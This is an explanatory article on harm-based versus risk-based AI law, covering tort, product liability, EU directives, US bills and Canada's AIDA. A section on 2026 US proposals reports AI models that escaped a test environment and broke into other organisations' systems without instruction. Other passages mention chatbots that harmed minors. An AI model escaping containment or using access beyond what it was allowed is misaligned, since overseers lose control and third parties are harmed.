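# Harm-Based and Risk-Based Approaches in AI Law and Governance

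## What harm and risk mean in a law

Harm-based and risk-based approaches are two ways of designing the law on artificial intelligence (AI). Under a harm-based approach, legal duties and remedies depend on injuries, losses and other setbacks that have already happened or that the legal text specifically names. Under a risk-based approach, duties depend on an advance assessment of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Courts that award damages to an injured person use a harm-based approach, while regulators who inspect aircraft and medicines before the public uses them use a mostly risk-based one.

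Both labels are common in debates about AI. For example, Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, in *The terminology of AI regulation*, describe the European Union's AI Act as using risk to set safety requirements, and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill that has since lapsed, as "harms-based". The labels are a rough guide at best, because most laws mix the two approaches and people use "harm-based" in different senses.

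### Harm, hazard, risk and uncertainty

Harm is a setback that has happened to a person, group or interest, such as a broken leg, an emptied bank account, or a job refused because of the applicant's sex. A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

A hiring program that has learned from skewed records to give women lower scores is only a hazard while it sits unused on a server. Once an employer runs applications through it, it creates a risk, whose size depends on how many women apply, how much weight recruiters give the score, and whether anybody checks the rejections. Harm occurs when a qualified woman loses the job because of the program. Product safety engineers break probability into similar factors. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, the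 probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, treats risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. The ISO/IEC guide defines risk in almost identical words. Article 3 doesn't define harm, but the guide does, and its definition covers damage to people's health, to property and to the environment. This difference matters because the guide's definition would assign almost no risk to the hiring program, which doesn't injure anyone or damage anything.

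Other definitions of harm are much broader. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives one written for the OECD after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Its definition of an "AI incident" covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and of labour and intellectual property law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It counts hate speech and disinformation as violations of rights, and damage to a company's reputation as harm to property. Under this definition, the hiring program is clearly risky. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the program could still disagree about its risk if they use different definitions of harm.

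Article 3(2) also does not specify how the "combination" of probability and severity should be calculated. The usual method is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. For example, a one in ten chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $100. But the definition does not require multiplication, so an assessor could give very severe outcomes extra weight and still follow the text.

"Hazard" also has two meanings. Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and they include near misses. The engineers call a near miss an event, and use "hazard" for whatever made it possible. The engineers' definition is more useful for comparing laws, because a badly built system can be dangerous for years before there is any event to report.

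Uncertainty is a situation in which nobody can give a well-founded probability. An insurer can estimate next year's car crashes from last year's. No comparable record exists for estimating the chance that a new AI model will help an amateur build a weapon, and each model differs from the one before, so any figure rests on judgement. Much of what is called risk in legal texts is, strictly speaking, uncertainty, and drafters often use words that don't require a number. Under the OECD's definition, a hazard need only be something that could "plausibly" lead to harm. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, a category for the most capable general-purpose models, depends partly on "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

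### Trigger and enumeration

Whether a law is "about harm" is really two questions, one about its trigger and one about enumeration. The trigger is what somebody must show before a duty, power or remedy applies, either that harm occurred or that there is a risk of it. Enumeration is whether the text names the harms, uses or outcomes that count. Either trigger can appear with or without enumeration, so there are four combinations.

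| | Text names the outcomes | Text leaves the outcomes largely open |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is the trigger** | Duty to report a "serious incident" under the AI Act | Ordinary tort law |
| **Risk is the trigger** | Frontier AI statute with a fixed threshold for catastrophe | Duties tied to "systemic risk" under the AI Act |

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove actual damage. No statute lists every kind of damage that qualifies, and judges have recognized new kinds over time, such as psychiatric injury, but they remain wary of purely financial losses.

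A serious incident under the AI Act also requires that something has gone wrong, but the Act lists the outcomes that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The item on fundamental rights is broad, so even this list leaves some doubt about what qualifies.

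A frontier AI statute, which covers the most capable general-purpose models of the day, may require a developer to plan against catastrophe before any harm has happened. It may also define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't require past harm either, but it is very broad because it includes negative effects on "the society as a whole".

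A single article of the AI Act provides examples for two opposite corners of the table. The "risk-based" label fits the Act's main design, in which duties grow with the assessed danger of a use, but not every provision. The "harms-based" label that Coleman and colleagues give AIDA is odder. They chose it because the bill classified systems by the level of harm they could do, but a law that classifies systems before they have hurt anyone is using a risk trigger.

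Some of the confusion comes from the separate question of when to legislate. *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature* (Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert, 2024) quotes Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, who told a World Economic Forum meeting in 2023: "We shouldn't regulate AI until we see some meaningful harm". This advice is about timing, so a parliament could follow it by waiting for the first bad accident and then passing a licensing law in which every duty depends on risk. Cocito and colleagues find that writers on European technology law often conflate risk, harm and damage, although the three concepts refer to different aspects of a problem.

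### Two systems with the same expected loss

Suppose system A, a program that approves bank transfers, causes 1,000 losses a year of $10,000 each. System B does no damage in an ordinary year, but each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss.

- System A: 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million a year
- System B: 1/100,000 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $10 million a year

The two systems have the same expected loss. After ten years, system A will have caused about 10,000 losses totaling $100 million and left behind bank statements, complaints and quite possibly lawsuits. System B will almost certainly have caused no losses and left no such records, because its chance of avoiding the disaster for ten years is 0.99999^10, or about 99.99 percent.

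The clean record is also almost no evidence of how likely a disaster is. A variant of B with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster would have an expected loss of $1 billion a year, a hundred times higher than B's. It would still have a 99 percent chance of a quiet decade, so ten uneventful years barely help distinguish the two. Showing from the track record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance is no more than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a disaster.

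The figure for system B must instead come from tests, an analysis of how a failure might unfold, or expert opinion. If that estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The example stipulates a probability, but in practice B would probably be a case of uncertainty.

A's record is also less reliable than it looks. Stolen money is easy to notice, but if A instead turned down loan applicants who would have repaid, many of them would never learn that a program had made a mistake, and nobody would count the harm.

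Under a harm trigger, A's victims have a claim every year, but B's have one only after the trillion-dollar loss, which no company could pay. A risk trigger can reach both systems in advance if someone with authority believes the estimate. Whichever trigger a statute uses, its coverage also depends on which harms it lists. A statute limited to single losses above $1 billion would cover B but none of A's 10,000 losses. One on unauthorised bank transfers would cover A and perhaps miss B.

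### Where the contrast came from

Lawyers were arguing over these labels in privacy law long before there were AI statutes. In the second half of the 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, mainly pressed companies to tell people what data they collected and to offer them a choice. In October 2001 its chairman proposed a different emphasis in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001), arguing that consumers probably worried most about the consequences of someone misusing their information. He named risks to physical security, such as stalking; economic injury, above all identity theft; and unwanted intrusions, such as spam and sales calls at dinner. He remarked that the injury from each intrusion is relatively small but the total can be great, which is the pattern of system A.

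The FTC later called this policy a "harm-based approach". Its *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Consumer Privacy* (2010), testimony to the US Senate, describes a shift to this approach in the early 2000s and contrasts it with imposing costly notice and choice for every use of information. Under the policy, the FTC brought 29 cases over lax data security from 2001 to 2010 and set up a national Do Not Call registry that grew to more than 200 million telephone numbers.

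The FTC's harm-based model covered likely harm as well as actual harm. According to *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2010), an FTC staff report, the agency used the model against practices that had caused bodily harm, financial loss or intrusion into people's daily lives, and against those "likely to cause" them. "Likely to cause" is a risk trigger. On this wording, the agency could act against a shop that left its customers' card numbers unprotected before anyone stole them. The model was harm-based because only a short list of harms counted.

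In the same report, the staff criticized the list of harms, not the timing. They wrote that for some consumers, harm also includes damage to reputation, the fear of being monitored, or simply having private information "out there". In the final version, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* (2012), the FTC urged companies to build privacy into products at every stage, but said that the parts going beyond existing law were not a template for enforcement. The older view still has defenders. *Redefining Privacy Harms Would Unleash a Flood of Litigation* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urges the FTC to concentrate on violations that lead to "tangible harm, not theoretical harm". That is narrower than the FTC's earlier position, since a practice merely likely to cause harm might not qualify.

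In Europe the contrast became sharper in 2014, while the EU was negotiating its General Data Protection Regulation. On 30 May the Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a statement on the risk-based approach, known as WP218. Its chair, Falque-Pierrotin (2014), sent the text to the US State Department a month later in reply to an American inquiry into big data. The authorities worried that people were presenting the risk-based approach as an alternative to established rights. They insisted that rights such as access, correction and erasure apply whatever the level of risk, and that only the effort a company must put into compliance, such as impact assessments and documentation, may vary with the risk.

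The eleventh of their thirteen points contrasts the two approaches directly. They wrote that the risk-based approach goes beyond a narrow "harm-based-approach" that looks only at damage, and should consider "every potential as well as actual adverse effect", up to and including a loss of social trust. Under this wording, an effect can count before it has happened, and it doesn't have to appear on a closed list of harms.

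The authorities did not name the FTC, and their description would have fitted its model only partly, because the FTC's list was narrow but its trigger already covered harm that was merely likely. They were responding to promoters of big data, who wanted regulators to worry less about the collection of data and more about its use. According to Falque-Pierrotin's enclosure, those promoters advocated a strong harm-based approach *built on risk management*. In 2014, "harm-based" was thus contrasted with "risk-based" in one passage and combined with risk management in another a few pages away.

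The two camps were closer on rights than their quarrel suggests. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that favoured risk management, wrote in *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) that it "does not alter rights or obligations", and borrowed the Working Party's phrase about a scalable and proportionate approach to compliance. The two sides differed more over what goes into the assessment. The think tank called risk management fundamentally a balancing test. The Working Party held that a company's legitimate interests should not count when measuring the risk to individuals, only when deciding whether the company may process the data at all.

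### Three points of comparison

Harm-based and risk-based laws lead people to measure different things. For system A, people can measure claims, complaints and sums lost, but for system B they have to use test results and estimates, whose quality is much harder to check.

Findings of harm and risk also differ in who can contest them. A customer who loses $10,000 to system A can take the loss to court. It is less clear how anyone outside the company can challenge a developer's claim that system B's yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The Working Party expected data protection authorities to challenge companies' risk analyses, which leaves the dispute to officials.

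For unlikely catastrophes, a law that applies only after harm occurs may take effect too late, while regulators applying a risk-based law may have no reliable estimate of the probability.

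## The case for liability after harm

Tort law already covers AI, so someone injured by a company's carelessness can sue without waiting for an AI statute. Supporters of this approach want lawmakers to rely mainly on such claims and close any gaps in the law, instead of asking a regulator to predict what a new technology will do. The Trump administration largely agrees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

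The first argument for liability is that a developer has a reason to prevent the damage its model does, as cheaply as it can, if it expects to pay for that damage and can afford to. The developer also knows far more about the model than any official does. A regulator writing rules in advance has to guess which failures will matter, and AI changes fast enough that many of those guesses will be wrong. A court has an easier job because the failure has already happened by the time a case arrives. There is an identified victim and a log file to examine, and the lawyers on both sides have reason to look for evidence.

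Damages also go to the person who was hurt, whereas a regulator's fine usually goes to the state. Because judges decide real disputes one at a time, the law can develop along with the technology. In June 2026 a German court applied an old idea about publishers to new software when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

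Ramakrishnan makes the most thorough recent statement of the case, and a more cautious one than Bessent's, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He defends negligence, the part of tort law that deals with carelessness, as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He values negligence for its breadth, because the duty to take reasonable care can apply whether a model is writing software, giving medical advice or helping run a business. It also covers a developer whose poor security lets thieves steal a model, or one that causes an accident with a system it uses only in-house. But Ramakrishnan does not think liability is enough on its own, and he wants regulators as well.

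### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions. The agent changes a patient's dose from 5 milligrams to 50, and she spends a week in hospital. To win a negligence claim against the developer, she has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty means that the developer owed it to people like her to be careful. She never bought anything from the developer, but courts generally recognise a duty to avoid foreseeable physical injury to strangers, so duty should be easy to establish. It would be much harder if the agent had only cost her money because, as Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. He gives the examples of an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations, causing severe distress.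 Even if the developer was careless, neither victim would have a negligence claim against anybody under existing doctrine, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. The wrong dose alone doesn't prove this, since careful companies also make mistakes. The patient might show that the developer ignored earlier reports of misplaced decimal points or left out a simple check on maximum doses. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. In an American lawsuit, the patient can demand it before trial, but she then has to pay lawyers and experts to interpret it.

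Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious failures will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the expense of finding that evidence lowers the settlements they can get and may stop them from suing at all. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts already allow a similar inference in some cases, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. In a stronger version of his proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

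To establish causation, the patient must usually show that they would have escaped harm if the developer had been careful. If 50 milligrams is a normal dose for some patients, a check on maximum doses would have let the prescription through, so a claim based on the missing check fails even though leaving it out was careless. The developer may also blame the pharmacist who approved the prescription. In California, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, because the legislature abolished that defence in 2025.

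Damage is the injury itself, which here includes hospital bills, lost wages and pain. If the patient had noticed the strange dose and thrown the pills away, she would have no claim for an injury, even though the agent's error and the developer's carelessness would be the same. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop before a threatened injury occurs, but a person normally can't claim damages until she has been injured.

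### How much care is enough

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour while the barge's attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is smaller than P multiplied by L. In general, a company has a duty to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

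System A, the program that approves bank transfers, causes 1,000 losses a year of $10,000 each. Suppose an extra identity check would cost its developer $300,000 a year and prevent 5 percent of those losses.

- Expected loss prevented: 5% × $10 million = $500,000 a year
- Cost of the check: $300,000 a year

The check saves $200,000 more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula. But the formula does not require every possible precaution. If having a person review every transfer cost $4 million and prevented another $2 million in losses, the developer could skip the review without being careless. The formula also addresses only breach. A's victims suffer purely financial losses, so a court might reject their negligence claim because the developer owed them no duty, even if it had been careless. They might have to rely on their contracts with the bank instead.

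Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and jurors who know that an accident happened may overestimate how foreseeable it was. Still, the formula captures the reasoning behind many breach decisions, and that reasoning concerns risk in the AI Act's sense. But a regulator may ask whether a precaution is worthwhile before the product is on sale, while a court normally asks only after somebody has been hurt.

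### Strict liability and defective products

Careful developers still cause harm. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will injure outsiders. System A still causes 950 losses a year with the identity check in place, and its developer owes the victims nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, the developer would owe them $9.5 million.

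Strict liability wouldn't necessarily make A's developer more careful. The developer would install the check under either rule, since even under strict liability, $300,000 for the check plus $9.5 million in damages is less than the $10 million in damages without it. The rules differ more in whether A stays on the market. If A earns $8 million a year before these costs, it would lose money under strict liability and the developer would withdraw it. This is the right result if $8 million is all that A is worth to anybody, because A then does more harm than good.

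But suppose A also saves bank customers $5 million worth of time that the developer can't charge for. A is now worth $13 million a year and costs $9.8 million, counting the check and the remaining losses. Society is better off with it, yet under strict liability the developer would still withdraw it. Ramakrishnan raises this objection to strict liability for foundation models. Many of their benefits go to people who never pay the developer. When a model finds a software flaw, for example, everyone who uses the software becomes safer. Under negligence, courts can consider such benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the share of benefits that AI developers can't charge for is larger than the share of harms they don't pay for. Nobody has measured this well for foundation models.

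Product liability is a middle course. A claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts use two main tests for a defective design:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.
- Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Claimants usually prove this by pointing to a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer at an acceptable cost.

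A court needs no expert to find that a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself fails the first test. The test is less useful for an agent that manages investments, because ordinary users may have no clear idea of how safe it should be, and may have come to expect mistakes after seeing many warnings. The risk-utility test suits technical failures better. The pharmacy patient could argue that the agent needed a rule flagging any tenfold change in a dose, and the court would compare the cost of the rule with the injuries it would prevent. This is very close to the Hand formula, so strict liability for defective designs is less strict than it sounds. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people bring such claims against AI developers under federal law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists a reasonable alternative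 design among the grounds for a claim.

American courts have not settled whether AI models are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. Ramakrishnan points out that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. He also finds product liability too narrow, because it generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution and so would miss many harms from in-house systems, stolen models and models that developers give away.

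### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to govern older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law, and ordinary courts will apply them.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes on a disk, inside a machine or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates can also be liable for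 defects that appear later.

Liability is strict but covers only listed kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death and bodily injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, except the defective product itself and property they use only for work. Loss or corruption of data is covered if they do not use the data professionally. The old directive's minimum of 500 euros for property claims no longer applies.

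Under the directive, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim. It would therefore help the pharmacy patient but not the victims of system A or a woman rejected by a biased hiring program. Europe has made claims easier for the people negligence law already treated best, and has left Ramakrishnan's black hole mostly unchanged.

The directive's biggest changes concern evidence. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This is a larger change in much of Europe than it would be in America, because many European courts give claimants little access to an opponent's files. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must make certain presumptions in her favour, which the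 defendant can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
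| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The pharmacy patient might not have to explain the agent's inner workings. She could argue that a tenfold overdose is an obvious malfunction and that her symptoms are typical of an overdose. This is roughly the product liability equivalent of the bolder version of the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. Because of the presumption about safety rules, a claimant can also use a breach of a risk-based statute to help win a claim for harm.

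Manufacturers keep some defences. Most importantly, they generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence under certain conditions. AI developers will probably rely on it often, because even they do not fully understand why their models behave as they do. A court would have to decide whether the defect was undiscoverable or the developer had not looked for it.

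### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims that the product rules do not cover. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims against businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. Where national law allowed compensation for discrimination, lost privacy or financial loss, the directive would have made such claims easier to prove.

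The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. To get this presumption, a claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system's output, and prove that the output led to the damage.

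Suppose an employer ignores a legal duty to monitor its hiring program, and the program rejects a qualified woman. Without the presumption, she would have to prove that proper monitoring would have changed her score, which could mean reconstructing how the program processed her application. With the presumption, the employer would have to show that its failure did not affect her score. But the directive would not have created any new right to compensation, so she would still have needed a claim under national law.

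In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Some critics had also doubted that the EU needed another liability law on top of the AI Act and the new product rules. But the product rules don't do what the proposal would have done. A victim of AI discrimination in Europe still depends on the rules of evidence in her own country. Some of those rules help her, such as those under EU equality law that can shift the burden of proof to the employer, but others were written for much simpler disputes.

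### American proposals of autumn 2026

In the United States, a series of hacking incidents involving AI models put liability on the political agenda. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no human had directly instructed the models to do this. Soon afterwards Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

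Existing law has difficulty with these cases. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, and it is hard to say who intended a break-in that an agent carried out on its own. Product liability also fits badly because the models were in testing. Stanciuc quotes the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, who fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

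The administration has nevertheless argued that existing liability laws will work better than new rules. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Courts also have few precedents for dividing the blame between the company that builds a model and the customer who uses it. Liability cannot replace regulation unless these gaps are filled, and two proposals in Congress would fill them in different ways.

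Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would impose a form of strict liability, making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue, meaning people who, like the pharmacy patient, have no contract with the developer.

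Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, chose a narrower subject and a different standard. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would hold both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October. The fullest account of its tests is in the Taiwanese press. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as follows:

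- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and state attorneys general could bring cases alongside the US Attorney General. The bill would also cover attempts and conspiracies, so part of it would apply even if a hack failed. The test for developers is otherwise a version of negligence. Neither this bill nor the CLAIM draft is law.

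If the Hugging Face break-in went to court under a strict liability rule like Trahan's, the parties would argue about what the agents did and what damage followed. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the court would also have to decide whether OpenAI's test environment was a reasonable safeguard. Considering that question is fairer to a developer that took great care, but it makes the case much more expensive for the victim.

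### Proof, small losses and delay

Critics of liability argue that victims often cannot prove what caused their losses. If System A's developer negligently omits the identity check, for example, the omission causes 50 of the 1,000 losses each year. A customer who can't show that her loss was one of the 50 can establish only a 5 percent chance that the omission caused it, and civil courts usually require more than 50 percent. If no customer has better evidence, the developer pays no damages, even if it negligently omits the check every year.

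Better access to evidence solves many such cases. The bank has a record of each transfer, so an expert could run the missing check on the old data and see which transfers it would have stopped. That is why the EU's disclosure rules matter. The presumptions help less here, because a 5 percent chance does not make a causal link likely.

When the 50 victims cannot be identified from the records, a court could instead award all 1,000 customers 5 percent of their losses. Each would get $500, and the developer would pay $500,000 in total, which equals the harm its negligence caused and is enough to make the $300,000 check worthwhile. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980 for women injured by the drug DES, who could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. It let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. But courts have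 rarely gone this far, so this approach remains only a possibility for AI.

When a harm is spread thinly across many people, each victim has little reason to sue alone. If an AI billing program wrongly charges two million people $5 each, they lose $10 million in total, as much as system A's victims, but nobody will hire an expert to recover $5. Collective lawsuits can combine the claims, and public officials such as state attorneys general can sue on everyone's behalf. Both work reasonably well when the company's records show who lost what. But the critics are largely right that they do little for people who, like wrongly refused borrowers, never learn that an AI system harmed them.

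Compensation also comes late. In the *Garcia* case, a mother sued in October 2024 over her son's death that February. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle her case and four related ones. That was nearly two years after the death, which is quick for litigation of this kind. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, and cases that end privately provide less guidance for later ones.

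Defenders reply that liability starts to work before anyone is hurt, because companies and their insurers expect lawsuits. Ramakrishnan suggests that AI companies take some risks seriously partly because they might have to pay damages, and mentions that Anthropic delayed the public release of a powerful model because of its hacking abilities. The delay is weak evidence for the effect of liability in particular, because Anthropic had other reasons to delay, including its reputation, and nobody knows what it would have done without the threat of lawsuits.

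Fear of lawsuits can also make companies less willing to look for danger, which is Ramakrishnan's main reason for thinking that liability is not enough on its own. Suppose the developer of the pharmacy agent is considering a test for tenfold dosing errors. If the test finds some and the developer fails to fix them all, the report may become the patient's best evidence in court. If the developer never runs the test, the patient has to prove that it should have and guess what the test would have found. A court order to disclose evidence doesn't help her much, because there are no test results to disclose.

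Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem, and that it is especially serious for frontier AI, where society depends on developers to discover what their own models can do. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate risks before harm occurs. He would still keep tort law as a backup, because the industry might capture its regulators and most of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that build them.

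## The case for listing harms in a statute

Ramakrishnan wants officials to make developers look for danger before anybody is hurt, which requires somebody to decide what counts as danger. A legislature can leave most of that decision to a regulator by writing "risk" into the law, or it can name specific harms and practices in the statute.

The first argument for listing harms in a statute is that anyone can read the list. A parent can check whether a law covers chatbots that encourage suicide, and complain to her representative if it doesn't. Politicians also have to defend each item in open debate, whereas few voters will ever notice how an agency interprets "significant risk".

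Companies gain too, because they know before a launch what could get them into trouble. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary made a similar argument while a Canadian parliamentary committee was studying an online safety bill in late 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), she wants the bill to state that companies' safety plans must address addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. Companies would then know that a plan without these elements would fail.

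A list can also save a regulator from arguing about how large a risk is. Suppose it wants to stop an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Under a law that refers only to risk, it might have to estimate how many users will upload pictures of real people, how far the images will spread and how badly the victims will suffer. The company could dispute every estimate. If the law specifically bans apps of this kind, the regulator only has to prove that the app produces such images.

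Listing harms matters most when a law restricts speech. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights only if they are "prescribed by law" and justified. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), the official statement on how the online safety bill affects Charter rights, puts freedom of expression first. A judge can examine a named category of content and decide whether restricting it goes too far. Under a vague duty to prevent "harm", companies might delete anything controversial to be safe.

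Canada is a good test of these arguments because its government has drafted two AI laws around lists of harms, one in 2022 and one in 2026.

### What AIDA would have required

The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Clause 5 listed three kinds of harm to individuals: physical or psychological harm, damage to property, and economic loss.

The same clause separately defined "biased output" as AI output that treats an individual worse, without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or disability. The definition excluded measures meant to reduce a group's disadvantages. The hiring program that gives women lower scores would have fallen under this definition even if a rejected applicant couldn't show that she had lost money.

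Most duties applied to "high-impact" systems. The company responsible for one would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output (clause 8) and check that its measures worked (clause 9). It would also have had to notify the industry minister as soon as feasible if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm (clause 12). The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense, or stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

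But the bill did not define "high-impact". Cabinet would have set the criteria later by regulation, along with the criteria for "material" harm, the rules on what justified treating people differently, and most of the system of penalties. In *Regulating AI in Canada*, the law professor Scassa (2023) called this almost a "regulatory blank cheque" and warned that key parts might never take effect if nobody wrote the regulations. She also objected that the minister who would enforce the law was responsible for promoting the Canadian AI industry.

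A company reading the bill in 2022 could therefore see which harms counted but not whether the bill covered its product, so the list gave it much less certainty than supporters of lists promise.

### Harms-based or risk-based?

Scassa treats AIDA as risk regulation, whereas Coleman and colleagues, writing for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, call it harms-based. Each description fits some of AIDA's clauses.

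| Clause | What it provided | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Definitions of harm and biased output | None |
| 8 | Duty to assess and mitigate risks from high-impact systems | Risk |
| 12 | Duty to notify the minister | Material harm, or its likelihood |
| 14 | Minister's power to demand records | Reasonable belief that harm or biased output could result |
| 17 | Minister's power to stop the use of a system | Serious risk of imminent harm |
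| 39 | Crime of making a dangerous system available | Serious harm that occurred |

The best evidence for the harms-based reading is at the two ends of the table. Clause 5 is a short, closed list. Under clause 39, a prosecutor would have had to prove that somebody suffered serious injury or substantial property damage, and that the defendant knew this was likely or was reckless about it. A separate part of the clause covered fraud that caused substantial economic loss.

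Coleman and colleagues relied instead on the bill's classification of systems, which is weaker evidence because the bill left that classification to cabinet. They also don't defend the approach they attribute to AIDA, and would prefer regulators to focus on risk because advanced AI systems cause problems that are hard to predict.

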